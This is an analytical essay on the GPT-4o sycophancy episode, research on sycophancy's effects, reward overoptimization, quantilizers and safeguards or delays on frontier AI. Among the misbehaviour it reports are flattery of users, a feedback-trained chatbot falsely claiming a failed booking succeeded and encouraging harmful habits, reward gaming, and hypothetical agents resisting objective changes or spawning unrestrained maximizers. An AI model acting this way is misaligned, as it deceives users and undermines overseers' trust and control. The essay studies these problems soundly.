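### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. According to *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by Low (2025), OpenAI trained it partly on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on this data were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "'wow' bump". Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

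In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI later concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. The total reward is the accuracy score plus a weight times the approval score.

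| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

If two changes each add 0.5 to the weight, either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead. Together they make flattery the better-rewarded answer.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four of them said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

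The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but OpenAI seems to have had a more specific warning than it described. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It decided to launch because the people who had tried the update liked it.

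The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. It restored a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have undone improvements in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT was still overly agreeable with some people through the spring and summer. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases can't show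 how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI considers it unsettled whether the chatbot played a causal role.

OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, add sycophancy tests, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to announce even small changes.

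In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH would have passed if the measure had been whether users in the A/B test returned daily. Flattery seems to have brought people back, at least during the test, whereas clickbait eventually drives them away. Flattery is similar to sensitive content in this way, because platforms lose users when they suppress such content.

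### Safer models and their effect on use

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress or unhealthy attachment and how often ChatGPT's answers fell short of the company's standards before and after the update. The percentages in the last column come from clinicians' comparison of the updated model with GPT-4o.

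| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Change in poor answers in actual use | Good answers on hard test cases, August to October | Change in poor answers from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | −65% | 27% to 92% | −39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | −65% | 77% to 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | −80% | 50% to 97% | −42% |

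Among 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other figures suggest. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% cut would bring the total reduction to at least 74%, but the clinicians counted only 39% fewer. They rated unusually difficult conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But their ratings are the more independent check, because OpenAI trained the model on its own definition of a good answer and then graded it by the same definition.

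The best public evidence that the safer model reduced use is an internal message reported by the *Times*. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The message doesn't show how much the safer model reduced use. Google had released a popular image generator after GPT-5 came out, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of similar users on the old and new models, so outsiders can't separate the effect of a colder chatbot from that of a stronger competitor.

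By December Altman was asking employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though OpenAI says it now keeps them from having too much influence. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But early in 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. Any loss from the safer models therefore didn't stop ChatGPT from growing quickly within months, although by then OpenAI had released newer models and let users choose a personality.

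OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. GPT-4o's users complained that the newer model's safeguards discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with the old one. The 0.1% probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Even so, probably only a small share of ChatGPT users strongly preferred it.

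Safeguards that apply only to rare conversations may reduce user approval even less. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", designed to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos was also narrow, affecting less than 1% of viewing, whereas GPT-5's cooler tone affected everyone.

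### What training on approval can teach a model

Researchers had described much of this problem before the April update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users gave poor ratings when it reported the error, and they couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, it acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

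The attempted fixes were unreliable. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from that data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but began to talk users out of traveling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

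Williams and colleagues designed these settings so that bad answers would earn approval. Their results show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would do so. They also show why OpenAI could miss a problem by looking at averages, because a chatbot that behaves badly with only 2% of users will still get good ratings from the other 98%.

### Do people benefit from the answers they prefer?

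*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, two of which appeared in a 2025 version of the paper. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot gave ratings 25% higher for how right they were and 10% lower for how willing they were to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

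In a separate experiment, whether the chatbot's tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict. A company therefore probably can't solve the problem just by removing emojis and exclamation marks.

These experiments compared agreeing with people to criticizing them, so some of the effect may have come from how people react to criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues avoided this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) by including a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal topics every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging.

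People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. Their willingness to ask the chatbot for personal advice also came closer to their willingness to ask friends and family.

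The drop in satisfaction was large, at 0.20 SD. New feed rankings typically change broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 SD. But the chatbot result was exploratory and used a narrower measure, and the participants had agreed to discuss their problems with a chatbot every other day. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so a commercial chatbot with memory might have a stronger effect.

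In a further study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to give objective advice as their reason. A company that trained one chatbot on these choices would give everyone the sycophantic style, although 45.4% preferred another.

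Studies of ordinary chatbot use are harder to interpret. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies by OpenAI and MIT, one of 4,076 ChatGPT users and one of 981 recruits. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely people may use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and found that more intensive early use predicted continued use, while sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Knowing which came first helps, but a worsening social life could still cause both the sustained companionship and the lower well-being.

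An experiment that asks people to stop using AI gives better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI became less lonely than a control group. The benefit was greater for those who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they normally spent using AI each day. If that pattern holds up, a daily time limit aimed at the heaviest users could miss many people who would benefit from using AI less. But the experiment removed AI altogether, so it can't show how much of the loneliness came from sycophancy.

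### When one company writes every answer

Feeds and chatbots involve the same conflict between immediate approval and later benefit, but a chatbot company has more direct control over what users read. When Facebook ranked posts higher for drawing comments, publishers and political parties wrote angrier posts, and the company could only change how it ranked them. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's responses themselves, and in October 2025 it trained the model to encourage users who preferred talking to AI to spend time with people too.

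A small test of a chatbot should also predict the results of a full launch better than a small test of a feed does, because a chatbot has no outside creators who adapt to the change. The people who tried HH used the same model that everyone else later received. The test misled OpenAI mainly because it measured whether people liked the answers and came back, and running it on more users wouldn't have corrected that.

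A chatbot can exploit its reward much as creators exploit a ranking algorithm. Meta's chatbot, for example, collected hearts from users by saying "bye". A chatbot can also write flattery tailored to each person, while a feed can only choose from posts that people have already written.

Undoing a mistake can be harder in a chatbot than in a ranking algorithm, because training mixes the effects of many rewards in one model. Facebook could set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and keep the rest of its ranking. To remove GPT-4o's flattery quickly, OpenAI had to restore an older model. It chose one that was still sycophantic because it didn't want to lose the improvements in math and coding.

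## What the platform evidence implies for limits on AI capability

Developers and governments are considering capability limits to address risks well beyond flattery. A capable AI system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or act in ways its developer can't control. Each kind of limit on ranking algorithms has a rough counterpart in AI, and the platform results suggest what benefits and drawbacks that counterpart might have.

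| Platform limit | AI counterpart | Likely cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective ranking | Optimizing less hard for a reward | Usefulness falls along with harm | Broad, but only as safe as the unoptimized system |
| New objective | New training reward | Small | Good until the system learns to exploit it |
| Demotion | Safeguards on dangerous subjects | Small if the subjects are narrow | Good where a classifier recognizes the harm |
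| Caps on notifications or time | Staged or restricted release, delays | Falls on whoever has to wait | Small if developers can make up the loss elsewhere |
| Opt-outs | Safety settings that users control | Very small | Very small unless protection is the default |

These predictions assume that AI systems respond to limits much as feeds do. Theory and experiments on imperfect rewards support some of the predictions but change the one about weaker optimization.

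### When weaker optimization helps

In the simple model of a feed, adding noise cut benefit and harm by the same proportion, so weakening the ranking was a poor way to reduce harm. But once a system has optimized an imperfect goal far enough, weakening it may both reduce harm and make it more useful.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose objective leaves out some of what people care about. Their example is a content feed whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designer can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximize only ad revenue and engagement quality.

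The table follows such a feed from a time-ordered start, using invented starting values.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the system maximizes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Almost fully optimized | 6.8 | 1.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

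Full optimization leaves people worse off than the time-ordered feed did. Stopping when the score is 4% below its maximum would raise total utility by 24%, so in this situation a mild limit is effective and gives up little of the score.

The loss in the example is modest because diversity and well-being never fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall without bound if at least one thing the objective omits can get bad enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of revenue is worth less and less compared with what it takes to produce. The theorem also assumes that the system pursues a fixed objective indefinitely, but platform engineers keep changing the weights.

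*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose between the two answers in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked them against the larger reward model's score, which they treated as true quality.

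One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was d × (α − β log d).

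With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. A developer who goes half that far, or 50% too far, still gets 75% of the maximum gain. At twice the best distance the gain is zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original ones. If a developer can't tell where the peak is, stopping too early is therefore safer than going too far.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. The simple model of a feed makes a similar assumption, so it can't represent a system past the peak. The fall could instead come from errors that become common only among extreme answers.

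The experiments are somewhat reassuring about larger models. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But both models are small by current standards, and they answered single prompts rather than carrying out long tasks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result, finding that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Developers therefore can't avoid overoptimization just by skipping the separate reward model.

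Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback to the theory. If a developer has M comparisons between answers and allows a KL divergence of K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested the part about M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The formula fitted very well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. A developer who doubles the data can justify raising K by only 0.7, and one who increases optimization much faster than this risks going past the peak. A sensible limit therefore depends on the quality of the feedback as well as the power of the system.

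Platform tests can't show where the peak is for AI. They suggest that feeds weren't far past the point where use peaks, because people generally spent less time on platforms when the platforms weakened their ranking. Nobody has measured welfare well enough to find where it peaks.

### Limiting how unusual an action can be

*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the quantilizer, a type of system defined by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. The system ranks these actions by estimated utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, instead of picking the best one it can find.

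A quantilizer takes any particular action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would, so

expected harm ≤ baseline harm ÷ q

With q = 0.1 and baseline expected harm of 0.01, expected harm is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. If 0.5% of the posts available to a feed are harmful, a feed that picks at random from the top 10% can't be more than 5% harmful, however inaccurate its value function is. Choosing the best of ten random answers gives the same bound, because it makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

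A limit that keeps an AI system close to a baseline is only as good as that baseline. Facebook's time-ordered feed increased the share of untrustworthy content because it removed ranking penalties along with predictions of engagement. Similarly, a developer who limits an AI model by training it less might lose some of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Quantilizers also give up much of the value of a very capable system. A quantilizer would need a q of about one millionth to reliably choose a solution that a person would think of one time in a million. Expected harm could then be a million times the baseline.

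MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan needs five steps, and a person has a one in 100 million chance of carrying out all five. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make each step ten times as likely, so the whole plan becomes up to 100,000 times as likely, with a probability of one in 1,000. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the factor at ten, but the designer would need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

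### Rewards that need regular correction

Platforms often lost little by changing a feed's objective, and in three recent tests of survey-based ranking, use rose slightly. A better reward could likewise improve an AI system without making it less capable. But the benefit may not last. Publishers adapted to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking within months, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because doing so earned heart reactions.

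In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular corrections can solve this. At each step, the designer gives the system an objective covering what people then care about most, and replaces it before the system has changed the world too much. These corrections improve utility as long as the system doesn't waste resources and acts slowly enough for people to react. If the system can also leave everything outside its current objective unchanged, repeated corrections lead to the best possible outcome.

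Facebook went through a slow version of this process, taking about three years to correct the weight it gave the angry reaction. The company also judged some fixes to its objective by their effect on that same objective, which was only supposed to be a means of bringing friends and family together. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how harmful it can be to treat a means as the goal. In its main example, a system gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage, and it earns a higher average score by staying there forever than by going on to the real goal.

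### Safeguards on dangerous subjects

Anthropic offers one of its most powerful Claude models in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "more permissive".

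Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such safeguards affect users. In Fable 5, released in June, queries on some subjects went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, users had the full model, as the platform evidence on narrow demotions would suggest.

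Still, nearly all the affected sessions may be harmless. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, they affect at least 399 harmless sessions for every dangerous one they catch. A platform would probably consider a classifier this imprecise useless for demoting clickbait. But it may be well worth using when the dangerous session could lead to an attack on a power grid and the harmless sessions get somewhat weaker answers.

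The average also doesn't show that safeguards affect some users more than others. A microbiologist will trigger safeguards on biology far more often than a novelist. Mythos reduces this burden for approved organizations, but not for a student or an independent researcher who can't get approval.

Platform results are a worse guide to how well the safeguards work. If a demotion misses 1% of harmful posts, roughly 1% of the harm remains, but someone planning an attack can keep trying. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one technique for getting around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. The real chance could be much lower, because repeated attempts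 probably aren't independent and a developer can ban accounts that keep trying, but attackers can also look for new techniques.

### Delays and restricted release

A developer can also limit when a system becomes available, or who gets it first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers so they could find weaknesses in important software before others had a model with the same abilities. An equal delay for everyone would not give this head start to the people who can reduce the danger.

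Anthropic has also delayed training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must slow down but shouldn't stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

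The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much difference such limits make, and Lifland (2026) gives its median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A waiting period here means the time before a company may use a new model to improve later ones.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
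| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them once pretraining starts. Notification caps have a similar weakness, since a platform can drop the notifications that make the least difference. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and slow the research itself.

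Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimates for the longest waiting period rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the estimates are very uncertain, and unlike the platform results, they come from a model of the future rather than an experiment.

A delay also postpones benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI-driven medicine would eventually save a million lives a year and arrives at the same time as the dangerous capabilities, a delay of two and a half days would lead to about 6,800 more deaths, and a delay of five months to about 417,000. To offset those deaths, the five-month delay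 would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by about 0.04 percentage points.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the losses from weakening a platform's ranking are a poor guide to the losses from limiting AI capability. Facebook users who lost the ranked feed lost some convenience and entertainment. People waiting for a medical treatment could lose much more, though the possible benefit of waiting is also larger.

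Postponing everything by a few days does little good by itself. Anthropic's case for a delay depends on what the company achieves in the extra time, so improvements in security and alignment are a better measure of success than the number of days.

Anthropic also has a disadvantage that its competitors don't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A platform faces similar pressure when it limits its feed and its rivals don't.

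### Settings and harms to other people

Optional protections on platforms did little because few people turned them on. An optional setting that made a chatbot less flattering would probably have the same problem, and a less flattering default would reach far more people.

An optional safeguard would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because anyone planning an attack could leave it off. Anthropic instead applies Fable's safeguards to everyone and lets only approved organizations use the more permissive version. Meta's settlement with the states works similarly, since a teenager can't lift the time limit without a parent.

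An ordinary user test is also misleading when a model can harm people other than its users. If a developer randomly gave some users a model with safeguards and others one without, the test would record the harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. It would miss most of the safeguards' benefit, because the victims of a cyberattack are unlikely to be in the test. Platform experiments had a milder version of this problem when they missed how publishers and political parties changed their posts. A developer that judges safeguards by user satisfaction will therefore tend to make them too weak.

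### Rare disasters and systems that plan

The platform studies measured common harms, such as exposure to toxic posts, so a large sample could reveal a change of a few percent. But AI developers may have to prevent a disaster before anyone has seen one. If a developer observes a million sessions without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at a 95% confidence level. At 100 million sessions a day, that would be 300 disasters a day. Ordinary testing can't rule out a danger this rare, so developers also have to look for it deliberately and reason about what a system could do.

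A system that makes long plans poses a different problem because it could find many more ways around a limit than a ranking algorithm could, or try to prevent people from changing its objective. A ranking algorithm usually chooses among existing posts and cannot stop an engineer from changing its weights. Even so, a feed that learned from users' responses to sleep reminders ended up increasing late-night use.

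In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that most known examples of AI systems exploiting their rewards are harmless, but that this may be a poor guide to more capable systems. They study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, such as a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing tests. An agent that acts at random will probably fail to get any change accepted, so it does little damage. A highly capable agent might find an extreme strategy that scores well on every measure its designers thought of but causes terrible harm that those measures don't capture.

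Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed objective tends toward catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This finding justifies limiting capability much more strongly than the platform tests do. But the theorem depends on assumptions about the agent that current systems don't fully meet, and developers can change those systems' objectives.

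A system might also get around its own limit by building another system. MIRI points out that an agent told to aim only for a good enough result might achieve it by creating another agent that maximizes without restraint. A quantilizer might avoid this, because a person would rarely create such an agent and the trusted distribution would therefore give that action a low probability.

### Whether to draw lessons at all

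One argument against using the platform evidence is that it could be falsely reassuring. YouTube demoted less than 1% of its videos and Facebook set one emoji's weight to zero, and both apparently gave up little by doing so. If an AI developer concludes from this that narrow fixes are usually enough, it may keep adding them to a system that needs a much stronger limit. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, and no platform has tried anything comparable.

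In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. The platform evidence is consistent with that narrower claim but can't settle Amodei's broader one.

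The platform evidence is most useful for what it shows about companies rather than algorithms. Meta left protective settings off because it expected them to reduce use, and OpenAI launched a flattering model because users liked it. Neither decision depended on whether the system could plan. An AI company that loses customers or falls behind its rivals because of a limit will face similar pressure to weaken it, even if the limit is meant to prevent far worse harm than a feed could cause.

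The platform evidence is also a reason to check what companies say about their limits. Facebook changed its ranking during the 2020 experiment, and outsiders later struggled to work out what the researchers had compared. Similarly, Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, said the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Outside readers can't settle this from an essay. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, and they could compare its original training schedule with what it did.
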